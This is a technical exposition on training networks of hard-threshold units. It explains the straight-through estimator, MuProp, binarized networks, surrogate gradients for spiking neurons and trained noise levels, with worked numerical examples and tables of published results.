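When the constant 1 replaces the step function's derivative, the update for a single output unit is the perceptron rule, η(t − y)x. The straight-through estimator extends this rule to hidden units, which have no target, by using ∂L/∂h from backpropagation in place of the error t − y.

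The constant derivative moves units far from the threshold as fast as those near it, but it also keeps pushing units that are already in the right state. Suppose the running unit is a hidden unit with w = 0.5 and outgoing weight v = 0.3, and the network's target is 1. The unit is on, so the network outputs 0.3. The estimated derivative for w is −0.7 × 0.3 = −0.21, so w grows, even though a larger w cannot raise the output. If a later example requires the unit to be off, training must first undo this growth.

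The window stops that growth once the pre-activation passes 1, but a unit outside the window gets no gradient from that example, just as with the true derivative of the step. The unit recovers only if updates from other examples move its pre-activation back inside the window. A smooth slope never reaches exactly zero, but far from the threshold it may be too small to matter.

### A slope in place of a difference

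The unit in the running example shows how large the bias can be. With w = −0.5 and Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, the unit outputs 0 with probability 0.841 and 1 with probability 0.159. The derivative dL/dy is y − 1, so it equals −1 when the unit is off and 0 when it is on. If r(a) is the exact slope of the smoothed activation, 0.484, the estimate is −0.484 or 0 and averages −0.407. The correct gradient is −0.242, so the average estimate has the right sign but is 68% too large in magnitude.

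The slope of the smoothed activation is correct here, so the whole error comes from the other factor. The correct gradient contains the difference L₁ − L₀, which is −0.5. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this difference is the average of dL/dy over all outputs from 0 to 1:

L₁ − L₀ = ∫₀¹ (dL/dy) dy.

The straight-through estimator evaluates dL/dy only at the two ends of this range and weights each end by how often the unit produces that output. In this example, the slope is −1 in 84.1% of passes and 0 in the rest, so the estimator's average is −0.841 instead of −0.5.

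The value −0.407 is also the gradient of the loss of the average output, computed earlier. The two match because, for squared error, dL/dy is linear in y, so its average over the noise equals its value at the average output. With this loss, one noisy hidden layer, a linear output and the exact smoothed slope, the straight-through estimator is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the loss of the average output. It omits the variance term, which in the example contributes +0.165 to the gradient of the expected loss.

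Other replacement derivatives also change the size of the average. The constant 1 and the window both give −0.841, and the logistic slope gives −0.198. Changing the learning rate can correct the size for one unit, but not for many units at different distances from their thresholds.

The bias depends on how much one unit changes the output, as Hinton's remark about small contributions suggests. In the next table, the unit from the running example is a hidden unit with outgoing weight v, and the network has a linear output and target 1. The slope is again the exact smoothed slope.

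| Outgoing weight v | L₁ − L₀ | Correct gradient | Straight-through average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.255 | −0.123 | −0.138 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.242 | −0.407 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.726 | −0.761 |

At v = 0.3, the loss is nearly linear between the two outputs, and the estimate is only 12% too large. At v = 3, switching the unit on moves the output from 0 to 3, past the target of 1, so the unit should stay off. But a small increase from 0 would lower the loss, and the unit is off in most passes, so the straight-through average pushes it towards firing. The estimate can therefore have the wrong sign even for a single layer. The sign is guaranteed to be right if dL/dy keeps the same sign between the two outputs, as it does when v is between 0 and 1. Work from 2019 onwards proves more general conditions.

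The straight-through estimator's advantage appears when there are many units. In the earlier example with 100 separate copies of the running unit, the score-function estimate for one weight had a variance of 5.80 even with the best constant baseline. The straight-through estimate has a variance of 0.031 for any number of copies, because the derivative of the total loss with respect to one output contains only that unit's error. Its squared bias is 0.027, so its expected squared error is about 0.06, roughly a hundredth of that of the unbiased score-function estimate.

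### The conditional-computation experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested several estimators on conditional computation, in which a network selects which of its parts to run for each input. Their network classified handwritten digits from MNIST. One path contained 2,000 linear hidden units. A second path, the gater, had 400 tanh units and 2,000 gates, and each gate's output multiplied the output of one hidden unit. If a gate outputs 0, the program can skip that hidden unit. A penalty kept each gate active for about 10% of the images, so the network needed only about 200 hidden units at a time.

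They compared four kinds of random gate. Straight-through and score-function gates both output 1 with a sigmoid probability p and 0 otherwise, and differ only in how they estimate the gradient. A noisy rectifier outputs max(0, a + ξ), which has a usable derivative whenever it is positive. A "stochastic times smooth" gate outputs √p with probability √p and 0 otherwise. Its average output is p, and backpropagation can pass through the smooth factor √p. The first four rows of the table show these gates, and the last three show gates without random binary decisions.

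| Gate | Training loss | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 0.0033 | 1.42% | 1.39% |
| Score function | 0.0099 | 1.78% | 1.89% |
| Noisy rectifier | 0.00067 | 1.52% | 1.87% |
| Stochastic times smooth | 0.0044 | 1.86% | 1.96% |
| Rectifier without noise | 0.000063 | 1.66% | 1.60% |
| Sigmoid with noise | 0.0018 | 1.88% | 1.87% |
| Sigmoid | 0.0032 | 1.97% | 1.92% |

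The straight-through gates had the lowest validation and test errors, which Bengio and colleagues called a surprise. The margin is small, since test errors of 1.39% and 1.60% differ by 21 of the 10,000 images, and the table gives one result per method. The two sigmoid baselines had only 200 gates and 200 hidden units and no sparsity penalty. This matched the amount of computation but not the number of parameters. The comparison with the score function is more informative, because both methods train the same kind of gate. The score-function gater needed a learning rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the rate in the rest of the network.

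This experiment had only one layer of binary units, so it did not test the estimator in the deeper networks where its sign is less reliable. The constant 1 worked better than the sigmoid's slope as the replacement derivative, but later evidence favours the slope. Gu, Levine and colleagues (2015) always included the slope in *MuProp*, citing a finding by Raiko and colleagues that it is often essential for the best performance.

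### Where unbiased estimates did better

Gu and colleagues wanted an unbiased estimator that still uses backpropagation. Their method, MuProp, first runs the network with every unit outputting its firing probability instead of a random 0 or 1. This pass is smooth, so ordinary backpropagation gives the slope of the loss there. MuProp then uses a straight-line approximation of the loss as a baseline for the score-function estimator. For one unit with firing probability h̄ and score s, the estimate is

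s · [L(h) − L(h̄) − L′(h̄)(h − h̄)] + L′(h̄) · F′(a) · x.

The last term adds back what the baseline removes on average, so the estimate stays unbiased. In the running example, it is −0.407, the straight-through average. The first term corrects this to −0.414 when the unit is off and 0.672 when it is on, with a mean of −0.242. With 100 copies of the unit and the best constant baseline, the variance is about 2.7, which is about half the score function's 5.80 but still far above the straight-through estimator's 0.031.

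The comparison also included the "1/2 estimator", which Gregor and colleagues introduced in 2014. It divides the straight-through estimate by twice the probability of the sampled output, so the loss gradients at the off and on outputs get equal weight on average. This removes the bias for a single unit with a quadratic loss. In the running example, the estimator gives −0.288 when the unit is off and 0 when it is on, which again averages −0.242.

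Gu and colleagues tried two kinds of task. In the first, a network predicted the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half, or several facial expressions from an average face. In the second, it learned to generate digits from hidden binary units, while a second network inferred their values from each image. The scores in the table are negative log-likelihoods on test data, or upper bounds on them for the generative models, so lower is better. The MuProp column shows the better of two versions.

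| Task | Score function with baselines | MuProp | Straight-through | 1/2 estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half digits, two hidden layers | 63.2 | 56.7 | 56.1 | 57.2 |
| Half digits, three hidden layers | 100.6 | 57.2 | 54.4 | 55.8 |
| Facial expressions | 38.2 | 28.2 | 27.7 | 27.6 |
| Generated digits, one hidden layer | 113.5 | 113.1 | 129.4 | 112.4 |
| Generated digits, two hidden layers | 99.7 | 100.4 | 119.9 | 103.5 |
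| Generated digits, three hidden layers | 97.5 | 98.6 | 116.7 | 99.3 |
| Generated digits, linked hidden units | 92.1 | 92.7 | 110.2 | 94.2 |
| Generated digits, ten-valued hidden units | 107.7 | 107.8 | 114.5 | 120.5 |

On the prediction tasks, the straight-through estimator was slightly better than MuProp and much better than the score function. On the generative models, it was 7 to 20 points worse than the best unbiased estimator. It did well with three hidden layers on the half-digit prediction task and badly with one hidden layer on digit generation, so having more layers does not explain the reversal. Gu and colleagues concluded that the performance of biased estimators can vary drastically with the loss and the architecture.

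The results favour MuProp itself less clearly. The score function with baselines did best on four of the five generative models, but MuProp converged three to four times faster on the model with ten-valued units. Gu and colleagues reported each method's best test result over several learning rates, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic.

### Networks with only +1 and −1

The straight-through estimator became widely known through networks that use hard steps for efficiency. In *Binarized Neural Networks* (2016), Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues trained deep networks whose weights and hidden-unit outputs were +1 or −1. Each of these numbers takes one bit instead of 32, and simple logic operations replace most multiplications.

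A weight restricted to two values cannot move by small steps, so Courbariaux and colleagues stored a real-valued copy of each weight. The forward pass uses the sign of the copy, the backward pass computes the derivative with respect to that sign, and the update changes the copy. If a copy starts at −0.05 and each update adds 0.02, the weight stays at −1 for two updates and flips to +1 on the third. Many small, noisy gradients can thus combine to flip a weight. Later work on low-bit language models uses the same method.

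For the hidden units, they replaced the derivative of the sign function with the window, and reported that leaving out the cut-off at 1 significantly worsened performance. They also clipped the real-valued weights to the range from −1 to 1, since they would otherwise grow very large without affecting the signs.

Adding noise drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 before the sign function turns the step in these units' average output into a straight ramp, and the window is the exact slope of that average. In one of the two implementations, the hidden units were random in this way during training. The other used the same backward rule with a deterministic sign function.

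Batch normalisation helped keep pre-activations inside the window. It rescales each unit's pre-activations over a small batch of examples to mean 0 and variance 1, then applies a learned scale and shift. If the rescaled values are roughly Gaussian, about 68% of them lie between −1 and 1 before the learned adjustment, so most units receive a gradient from most examples.

Courbariaux and colleagues tested the networks on MNIST, SVHN (street-view house numbers) and CIFAR-10. The MNIST networks had three hidden layers of 2,048 or 4,096 units, and those for the other two data sets were convolutional. The table compares their two implementations with the best conventional network they listed for each data set.

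| Data set | Test error, binarised networks | Test error, best conventional network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.96% and 1.40% | 0.94% |
| SVHN | 2.53% and 2.80% | 1.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.15% and 11.40% | 7.62% |

The better binarised network nearly matched the conventional one on MNIST but made a third more errors on CIFAR-10. An earlier network that binarised only the weights had an error rate of 9.90% on CIFAR-10, so most of the gap does not come from the hard activations. The binarised networks also trained more slowly than conventional ones.

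These results showed that the straight-through estimator can train deep networks of hard units on real images. The score function failed to do this on CIFAR-10 in the later test by Shekhovtsov and colleagues. The results do not isolate the straight-through estimator's contribution, because the training method also relied on batch normalisation, clipped weights and an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

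The speedups were smaller than the 32-fold reduction in memory use. On a graphics processor, the binary matrix multiplication ran 3.4 times as fast as Nvidia's standard library, and the complete MNIST network ran seven times as fast as with an unoptimised program. Training still required the real-valued copies of the weights, which Courbariaux and colleagues described as the remaining bottleneck.

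## Surrogate gradients in spiking networks, 2018 to 2026

A spiking neural network consists of hard-threshold units that add up their input over time. When a unit's total reaches a threshold, the unit emits a short pulse, called a spike, and the total drops. Surrogate-gradient training applies the straight-through rule at every time step, usually with a bell-shaped replacement derivative. Sander Bohte used it for spiking neurons in 2011, and several groups took it up in 2018. The method works with many different replacement functions, and a 2024 analysis relates it to noisy networks. A surrogate gradient is generally not the gradient of any loss.

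### A threshold unit with memory

The usual model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, write it in discrete time. Without their separate equation for the input current, a neuron with input spikes xⱼ[n] at time step n follows

U[n+1] = λU[n] + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ[n] − S[n],

S[n] = H(U[n] − 1).

U is the membrane potential, which takes the place of the pre-activation, and the threshold is 1. The factor λ makes the potential decay, and equals e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, for time steps of 1 ms and a time constant of 10 ms. The term −S[n] resets the neuron by lowering the potential by 1 after a spike, though some models set the potential to 0 instead. If λ is 0 and there is no reset, the neuron has no memory and reduces to a hard-threshold unit with a bias of −1.

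Suppose λ is 0.5, the potential starts at 0, and a single input with weight 0.4 spikes at every step. The potential rises to 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75 and approaches 0.8, so the neuron never fires. If it should fire at step 4, the loss ½(S[4] − 1)² is 0.5 for every weight below 0.533.

Differentiating the two equations with respect to w gives

∂U[n+1]/∂w = λ · ∂U[n]/∂w + x[n] − ∂S[n]/∂w,

∂S[n]/∂w = H′(U[n] − 1) · ∂U[n]/∂w.

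At time step 4, ∂U/∂w is 1.875, so the potential does respond to the weight. But the second equation multiplies this derivative by H′, which is 0 at every time step. Backpropagation through time treats the network as a deep network with one copy of each neuron per time step. An error signal can pass from one copy to the previous one through the decay factor λ. But a hidden neuron affects the rest of the network only through its spikes, so every path from its weights to the loss passes through a step function whose derivative is zero.

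### Two replacement derivatives

The surrogate-gradient method replaces H′(U[n] − 1) with h(U[n] − 1) and leaves the rest of the calculation alone. Two common choices, with x as the distance from the threshold and k as the steepness, are

fast sigmoid: h(x) = 1/(1 + k|x|)²,

arctangent: h(x) = (k/2)/(1 + (πkx/2)²).

The first is the slope of x/(1 + k|x|), an S-shaped curve that is quick to compute. It comes from SuperSpike, a learning rule that Zenke and Ganguli published in 2018. The second is the slope of an arctangent scaled to run from 0 to 1. *Direct training high-performance deep spiking neural networks*, a review, lists it as the one used in SEW ResNet, a deep spiking network for images.

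In the example, the neuron is 0.25 below the threshold at step 4. The arctangent surrogate with k = 2 gives h = 0.62, so the surrogate gradient of the loss is −0.62 × 1.875, or −1.16. Two updates with η = 0.05 raise the weight to 0.458 and then to 0.536, which is enough for the neuron to fire at step 4.

The table compares both functions with the slope for Gaussian noise.

| Replacement derivative | x = 0 | x = −0.5 | x = −2 | x = −10 |
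|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast sigmoid, k = 10 | 1 | 0.028 | 0.0023 | 0.0001 |
| Arctangent, k = 2 | 1 | 0.288 | 0.025 | 0.0010 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 0.798 | 0.484 | 0.00027 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ |

Far from the threshold, the arctangent and fast sigmoid slopes fall with the square of the distance, while the Gaussian slope falls exponentially. At η = 1, a memoryless unit that starts at w = −10 therefore reaches zero after about 3,300 steps with the arctangent and 34,000 with the fast sigmoid. With the Gaussian slope, it never reaches zero in practice. The arctangent slope is also the density of Cauchy noise, which has such heavy tails that its variance is infinite.

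Most programs simplify the calculation further by dropping the term −∂S[n]/∂w, which comes from the reset. Neftci and colleagues report that this gives better results in practice, and *General Self-Prediction Enhancement for Spiking Neurons* (2026) still follows their advice.

### Which properties of the surrogate matter

Until 2021, researchers had used different surrogates on different problems, so nobody could compare the surrogates. Zenke and Vogels (2021), in *The Remarkable Robustness of Surrogate Gradient Learning for Instilling Complex Function*, trained the same network on the same problem and changed only the surrogate. In their synthetic task, 20 input neurons fire once each within 50 ms, so firing rates carry no information, and the network has to assign the pattern of spike times to one of ten classes. Each hidden layer had 100 neurons, and the network could not solve the task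 without a hidden layer.

For each surrogate, Zenke and Vogels searched over steepness and learning rate and compared the best results.

| Change to the surrogate | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fast sigmoid, sigmoid slope or triangle | Same best accuracy; the fast sigmoid worked over the widest range of steepness |
| Constant 1 | About as poor as a network without a hidden layer |
| Peak height k instead of 1, reset ignored | None |
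| Peak height k, gradient also flows through the reset | Lower, and worse with more layers |
| Peak height k, gradient also flows through recurrent connections | Falls to chance |

The constant surrogate gradient failed here, although it worked better than the sigmoid's slope in the conditional-computation experiment of Bengio and colleagues, where the gates had no memory. In a spiking network, a constant gives time steps when the neuron is far from firing as much weight as those when it almost fires, so the update does not emphasize the steps where a small change would matter.

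The height of the peak matters when the gradient passes through the surrogate repeatedly. If the reset stays in the gradient calculation, each step back in time multiplies the error signal by λ − h(U[n] − 1). With λ = 0.905 and a peak of 1, this factor lies between −0.095 and 0.905, so the signal cannot grow. With a peak of 10, the factor can reach −9.1, and a few time steps near the threshold are enough to make the gradient explode. Without these repeated passes, a higher peak only rescales each layer's gradient. The optimiser Adam, which Zenke and Vogels used, largely cancels this rescaling because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradient.

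They then kept the fast sigmoid with k = 10 and moved to other data. The networks reached 98.3% test accuracy on MNIST, with each pixel coded as the time of a single spike, and 82% on the Spiking Heidelberg Digits (SHD), recordings of spoken digits that a model of the inner ear had turned into spikes. On Speech Commands, a set of 35 spoken words given as raw audio features, recurrent networks reached 85.3% and networks without recurrent connections 70%. These experiments all used the same surrogate, so they do not test whether its shape matters. The evidence that shape hardly matters comes from the synthetic task and small networks.

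A later experiment shows a larger effect. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Spiking Neural Networks for Sensing-Aided Beam Prediction*, trained a spiking network to choose one of 32 radio beams from a camera image. It was right 58.0% of the time with the arctangent surrogate and 46.5% with the slope of a sigmoid. The standard sigmoid slope is several times wider than their arctangent and a quarter as high, so the surrogates differed in scale as well as shape. Nguyen and colleagues do not mention retuning the learning rate for each surrogate, which Zenke and Vogels did.

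Training that adjusts the firing threshold can also change the surrogate's width. *Stabilizing Direct Training of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the surrogate's active region and scale then depend on whether the program uses the difference between potential and threshold or their ratio. With the difference, the region keeps its width as the threshold changes, whereas with the ratio, the region widens and the slope shrinks as the threshold rises.

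### One noisy neuron

In *Elucidating the Theoretical Underpinnings of Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, Gygax and Zenke (2024) examined why surrogate gradients work. They first analyzed a single neuron with "escape noise", which is the noisy threshold unit from earlier sections with logistic noise. If the surrogate derivative is the slope of the neuron's firing probability, the surrogate gradient is the exact gradient of the neuron's average output.

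This result is about the neuron's output, and it applies to the expected loss only if the loss is linear in that output. In the running example with w = −0.5, squared error and σ = 0.5, the exact slope still gave an average gradient of −0.407, while the correct gradient was −0.242.

### The chain rule in a noisy network

With several layers, the equality does not hold even for the output. The chain rule gives a product of derivatives, and the average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the factors are independent. Gygax and Zenke note that they are not, because each layer's activity depends on the layer below.

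For example, suppose the running unit feeds a second unit through a weight of 1, and the second unit has a bias of −0.5 and the same noise. Switching the first unit on raises the second unit's firing probability from 0.159 to 0.841. The derivative of the average output with respect to w is therefore 0.484 × 0.683, or 0.330. The surrogate calculation replaces the difference in firing probability, 0.683, with the second unit's slope, 0.484, and gives 0.234, which is 29% too small. If the connecting weight is 0.1 and the bias is −0.05, the error is only 0.3%.

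Gygax and Zenke justify the surrogate calculation with stochastic automatic differentiation, a method that Arya and colleagues introduced in 2022 for programs that make random yes-or-no choices. The method keeps the random draw fixed and considers a small increase ε in the firing probability p. A unit that is already on stays on, while one that is off switches on with probability ε/(1 − p). The stochastic derivative therefore consists of the slope of any smooth change (here 0), the rate of jumps (here 1/(1 − p)) and the value after the jump (here 1). Following both the original value and the alternative through the rest of the network gives an unbiased derivative, much as the on-off difference does.

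Backpropagation needs a single number for each link in the chain, so Arya and colleagues also defined a smoothed derivative, which multiplies the size of the jump by its rate. Smoothing introduces bias. For the running unit, p is 0.159, and the smoothed derivative is 1.19 when the unit is off and 0 when it is on. For a small decrease in p instead, the values are 0 when it is off and 6.30 when it is on. Any mixture of the two versions is valid if its weights sum to 1. With weights 1 − p and p, the result is exactly 1 in both states. The chain rule then leaves only the slope of the firing probability, which is the surrogate derivative.

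The surrogate gradient can therefore be derived for networks with several noisy layers, and the derivation implies that the surrogate's shape should match the noise. The argument also covers spiking neurons, because their decay only filters the input before the threshold. But it does not remove the bias or make the surrogate gradient the only valid choice. Equal weights, which amount to the 1/2 estimator that Gu and colleagues tested, are just as valid and give 0.59 and 3.15.

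Followed strictly, the derivation also keeps the gradient through the reset. Gygax and Zenke found that keeping it lowers accuracy if the surrogate's peak grows with its steepness and makes no difference otherwise, which agrees with the 2021 results.

### A gradient without a loss

Researchers often describe the method as gradient descent on a smoother loss. Neftci and colleagues write that one can think of the surrogate gradient as the gradient of a "virtual surrogate loss", and *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey by Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), repeats the idea. Neftci and colleagues plotted this loss for a small network by integrating the surrogate gradient along a straight line from the initial to the final weights. The curve is smooth and descends where the true loss has plateaus.

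Such a curve exists for any continuous rule, because along a single line every continuous function is the derivative of another function. Across several dimensions, the rule is a gradient only if every route between the same two points gives the same total, which means the total around any closed loop is zero.

Gygax and Zenke ran this test numerically. They built a small network of steep sigmoids, which has a true gradient, and used the slope of a flatter sigmoid as the surrogate. Then they moved the weights around a circle and added up the changes each gradient predicted. The total was zero for the true gradient but not for the surrogate, however finely they divided the circle.

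The smallest network with a hidden unit shows the same thing by hand. Let a hard hidden unit have input 1 and weight w, and let it feed a linear output with target 1 through the weight v. As long as w is negative, the unit is off and the loss is 0.5. The surrogate gradient is 0 for v and −v · h(w) for w. Now take the weights around a rectangle:

1. With v = 1, raise w from −0.5 to −0.1. With the arctangent surrogate at k = 2, the predicted change in the loss is −0.223.
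2. Lower v to 0. The predicted change is 0.
3. Move w back to −0.5. The predicted change is 0, because v is 0.
4. Raise v back to 1. The predicted change is 0.

The weights are back where they started, but the predicted changes add up to −0.223. No function of the weights can have this gradient, because it would need two different values at the starting point.

If we differentiate the output instead of the loss, averaging over matched noise corrects the surrogate derivatives in this case. They average to Φ(w/σ) for v and v · φ(w/σ)/σ for w, which are the true derivatives of the average output vΦ(w/σ). With a second noisy layer, the 29% error above returns.

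The surrogate gradient can also have the wrong sign, as the straight-through gradient did in the earlier network with two opposing paths. Gygax and Zenke found a similar case in their network of steep sigmoids, where the surrogate was four times flatter than the true activation function. They conclude that surrogate gradients generally reduce the loss but need not lead to a local minimum.

### Simulations with and without noise

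Gygax and Zenke trained noisy and deterministic versions of the same spiking networks. In the first task, 200 output neurons had to reproduce a picture of an Oxford library as a pattern of spikes over 198 ms. The deterministic network was slightly better at placing spikes in the exact millisecond, but the two were equal under an error measure that tolerates small shifts in time.

For the second task, SHD, Gygax and Zenke trained networks with three recurrent convolutional layers, using six random starts for each version. The noisy networks reached a test accuracy of 85.1% ± 1.3, and the deterministic ones 84.3% ± 1.0. A noisy network did equally well with its noise switched off, but a deterministic network did badly with noise added.

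These results show that surrogate gradients can train noisy spiking networks. They do not test the advice to match the surrogate to the noise, because the SHD networks combined sigmoid noise with a fast-sigmoid surrogate.

### Deterministic networks

Nearly all spiking networks in use are deterministic, and the theory covers them less well than noisy ones. Gygax and Zenke treat them as a special case in which a single fixed pattern of spikes replaces an average over random patterns. On a small synthetic task, the deterministic update differed only slightly from the average noisy update.

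The matching rule doesn't help when a neuron has no noise, because its firing probability is then infinitely steep and the matching surrogate is the Dirac delta again. Zenke and Vogels found that training becomes unstable even before the surrogate reaches that limit if the gradient flows through the reset. In practice, researchers choose a much flatter surrogate, as if the neuron had noise that the forward pass leaves out, and set its width by trial and error. For example, *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Classification From Event-Based Vision Using Convolutional Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) uses the slope of an arctangent, with its peak tuned to 0.3.

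According to *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), a surrogate that differs from the true slope changes the gradient's direction as well as its size, and the error in direction grows with network depth. This comparison, like Gygax and Zenke's sign example, requires a network with a smooth activation function.

### Accuracy in 2026

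Large spiking networks now do well on ImageNet-1k, a standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. The best are transformers, which use attention to relate different parts of an image. The first three results in the table come from *Adaptive Spiking Neurons for Vision and Language Modeling* (2026), the fourth from *SAFformer* (2026), and the last two from Al Mubasher and Awad.

| Network | Training | Accuracy on ImageNet-1k |
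|---|---|---|
| Spikformer | Direct | 74.81% |
| Spike-Driven Transformer | Direct | 77.07% |
| Spikingformer | Direct | 77.64% |
| SAFformer, 27 million weights | Direct | 80.44% |
| QKFormer, 65 million weights | Direct | 85.65% |
| SpikeZIP-TF | Converted | 83.82% |

For comparison, Al Mubasher and Awad cite 77.1% for ResNet-50, an older conventional network. The architectures in the table differ in many ways, so the rise from 74.81% to 85.65% is weak evidence about the surrogate itself. The results do show that a biased gradient is good enough to train large spiking networks. Training runs on ordinary graphics processors, even if the finished network is meant for a low-power brain-inspired chip.

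Conversion avoids the surrogate gradient by training a conventional network with backpropagation and then replacing its units with spiking neurons whose firing rates approximate the original outputs. Converted networks used to need thousands of time steps per image, but newer methods such as SpikeZIP-TF need far fewer. *Spiking Neural Networks Incrementally Track Firing-Rate Networks* (Oh and Lee, 2026) extends the approach to continuous streams of video, audio and sensor events. Its converted networks keep their state from one frame to the next, so they only have to compute what has changed. On three streaming benchmarks, their peak accuracy was higher than that of directly trained networks, and their accuracy with few time steps per frame was similar.

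The accuracy lost to the surrogate gradient is harder to establish. In the beam-prediction task, Nguyen and colleagues replaced binary spikes with continuous sigmoid outputs, and accuracy rose from 58.0% to 67.0%, about the level of a conventional ResNet-50. They attribute the gap to binary communication between layers, but a network with sigmoid outputs also has an exact gradient, so the experiment changed both the signal and the training method. They also tested a second surrogate, which did worse than the first, but a better gradient might still have closed part of the gap.

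## Networks that learn or anneal their noise, 2018 to 2026

Researchers usually choose the width of a surrogate derivative by trial and error. If the hard units contain real noise, gradient descent can train the noise level σ together with the weights. Such networks keep their noise when in use. The trained noise levels tend to settle above zero, at values that depend on where they start. Annealing methods instead reduce the noise to zero during training, which leaves a network of plain steps. Annealing works best when the layers harden in order from the input upwards, though it brought no gain over fixed noise in a comparison on CIFAR-10.

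### Stochastic resonance

A hard-threshold unit cannot respond to a signal too weak to reach its threshold. Greenwood, Müller and colleagues (2003), in *Statistical Analysis of Stochastic Resonance in a Thresholded Detector*, explain that added noise lets such a signal cross the threshold occasionally, while very strong noise hides it. The unit therefore responds best at a moderate noise level. Physicists call this effect stochastic resonance and first described it in models of the climate.

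Suppose a unit's pre-activation is −1 when a signal is absent and −0.5 when it is present. Without noise, the unit never fires. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, it fires more often when the signal is present, and the difference in firing probability is Φ(−0.5/σ) − Φ(−1/σ). This is 0.0000003 at σ = 0.1, peaks at 0.161 when σ = 0.74, and falls to 0.039 at σ = 5. *Stochastic Resonance Improves the Detection of Low Contrast Images in Deep Learning* (2025) reports a noise benefit of this kind in a trained recurrent network that classifies faint digit images.

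Patel and Kosko (2009) show when noise helps a threshold detector. For a signal that takes the values −A and A, both below the threshold θ, noise increases the information in the output if and only if its mean lies outside the interval from θ − A to θ + A. A mean inside the interval lifts A above the threshold and leaves −A below it, so the detector already distinguishes the two values perfectly and random fluctuations can only cause errors.

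Adjusting the threshold can therefore give the same benefit as adding noise. In the example, raising the bias by 0.75 puts the threshold midway between the two pre-activations, and the unit is then always right without noise. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) makes the general point that resonance occurs only in systems that one could also improve by changing something other than the noise. Training adjusts the biases anyway, so a threshold network needs noise mainly to obtain a slope.

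### Arrays of noisy thresholds

A noisy unit outputs 0 or 1, while its smoothed activation Φ(a/σ) lies in between. Duan, Duan and colleagues (*Noise-Boosted Backpropagation Learning of Feedforward Threshold Neural Networks for Function Approximation*, 2021) produced the smoothed value from hard units by replacing each hidden unit with an array of T hard units that share its pre-activation but have independent noise. The array outputs the fraction that fire. Liu, Duan and colleagues (*Enhancing threshold neural network via suprathreshold stochastic resonance for pattern classification*, 2021) used the same design to classify data and handwritten digits. They were interested in hard units because they are simple and cheap to build.

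The average output of the array is Φ(a/σ), and its standard deviation is

√(Φ(1 − Φ)/T),

where Φ stands for Φ(a/σ). In the running example with w = −0.5 and σ = 0.5, the firing probability is 0.159, so an array of 100 units has a standard deviation of 0.037. Reducing this to 0.01 takes about 1,300 units.

Without noise, all the units in an array switch together, so the output takes only two values however large T is. With independent noise, the fraction that fires rises gradually with the pre-activation, even if the signal is strong enough to cross the threshold by itself. This effect is called suprathreshold stochastic resonance. According to *Optimal Stimulus and Noise Distributions for Information Transmission via Suprathreshold Stochastic Resonance*, arrays of more realistic model neurons behave the same way, and the effect has inspired a proposal for better cochlear implants.

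Here too, giving each unit a different threshold could replace the noise. Suppose the T units have fixed thresholds at the points where Φ(a/σ) equals 0.5/T, 1.5/T, and so on up to (T − 0.5)/T. The fraction that fires is then a staircase that never differs from Φ(a/σ) by more than 1/(2T). For 100 units the largest error is 0.005, well below the random array's typical error of 0.037 in the example. The random array has the practical advantage that all its units can be identical.

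Training uses ordinary backpropagation in a smooth network, with Φ(a/σ) as the activation function and its exact slope in the backward pass, so it does not need to simulate the array. It therefore minimises the loss of the average output. The finite array is used only when the network runs after training, and it adds random error. For a linear output with weights vₖ, this raises the expected squared error by Σₖ vₖ² Φₖ(1 − Φₖ)/T.

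### The gradient for the noise level

The smoothed activation depends on σ through the ratio a/σ, whose derivative with respect to σ is −a/σ². By the chain rule,

∂Φ(a/σ)/∂σ = −(a/σ²) · φ(a/σ).

The derivative of the output with respect to σ has the opposite sign to a, so more noise moves the output towards ½. Gradient descent multiplies this derivative by the error signal from the layer above and updates σ as it would a weight.

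In the running example, the derivative of the output with respect to the noise level σ is 0.484. The output is 0.159 and the target is 1, so the gradient of the loss with respect to σ is −0.841 × 0.484 = −0.407, and gradient descent raises σ. Once the weight is positive, more noise would lower the output, so gradient descent reduces σ again.

The noise level is partly redundant. Multiplying a unit's weights, bias and noise level by the same positive number leaves a/σ unchanged, so the loss does not change either. The gradient has no component in that direction. With very small steps, the sum

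|w|² + b² + σ²

therefore keeps its starting value for each unit throughout training. In the example there is no bias, and w² + σ² stays at 0.5. The noise level rises from 0.5 to 0.707 as the weight reaches zero, then falls towards zero as the weight approaches 0.707.

With a target of 0.3, training stops with the noise still above zero, at σ = 0.63 and w = −0.33, where the unit fires 30% of the time. If σ starts at 2 instead of 0.5, it ends at 1.83 with w = −0.96, and the unit fires at the same rate. A trained noise level above zero thus indicates that the task requires a graded output, but the value of σ means little without knowing the size of the weights.

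The update does not constrain σ to be positive, and when σ is small, one ordinary step can make it negative. For a unit at distance σ from its threshold, the derivative of the activation with respect to σ has magnitude 0.242/σ, which is 24 at σ = 0.01. A negative σ makes the activation fall as its input rises. Training ln σ instead keeps σ positive, and the derivative with respect to ln σ never exceeds 0.242 in magnitude.

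### Experiments in 2021 and 2022

Duan and colleagues trained the noise level σ with stochastic gradient descent and found that it converged to a value above zero. They used the bounded slope of the smoothed activation to guarantee local convergence. The bound is about 0.4/σ, so it becomes weaker as the noise shrinks.

They also proved that their method gives a smaller total error than adding noise directly to the inputs or weights. An and colleagues explain the advantage with Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss such as squared error, the loss of an average output is never larger than the average of the losses. The difference is the variance term from the section on Gaussian noise. A finite array keeps 1/T of that term, so a small array has less of an advantage.

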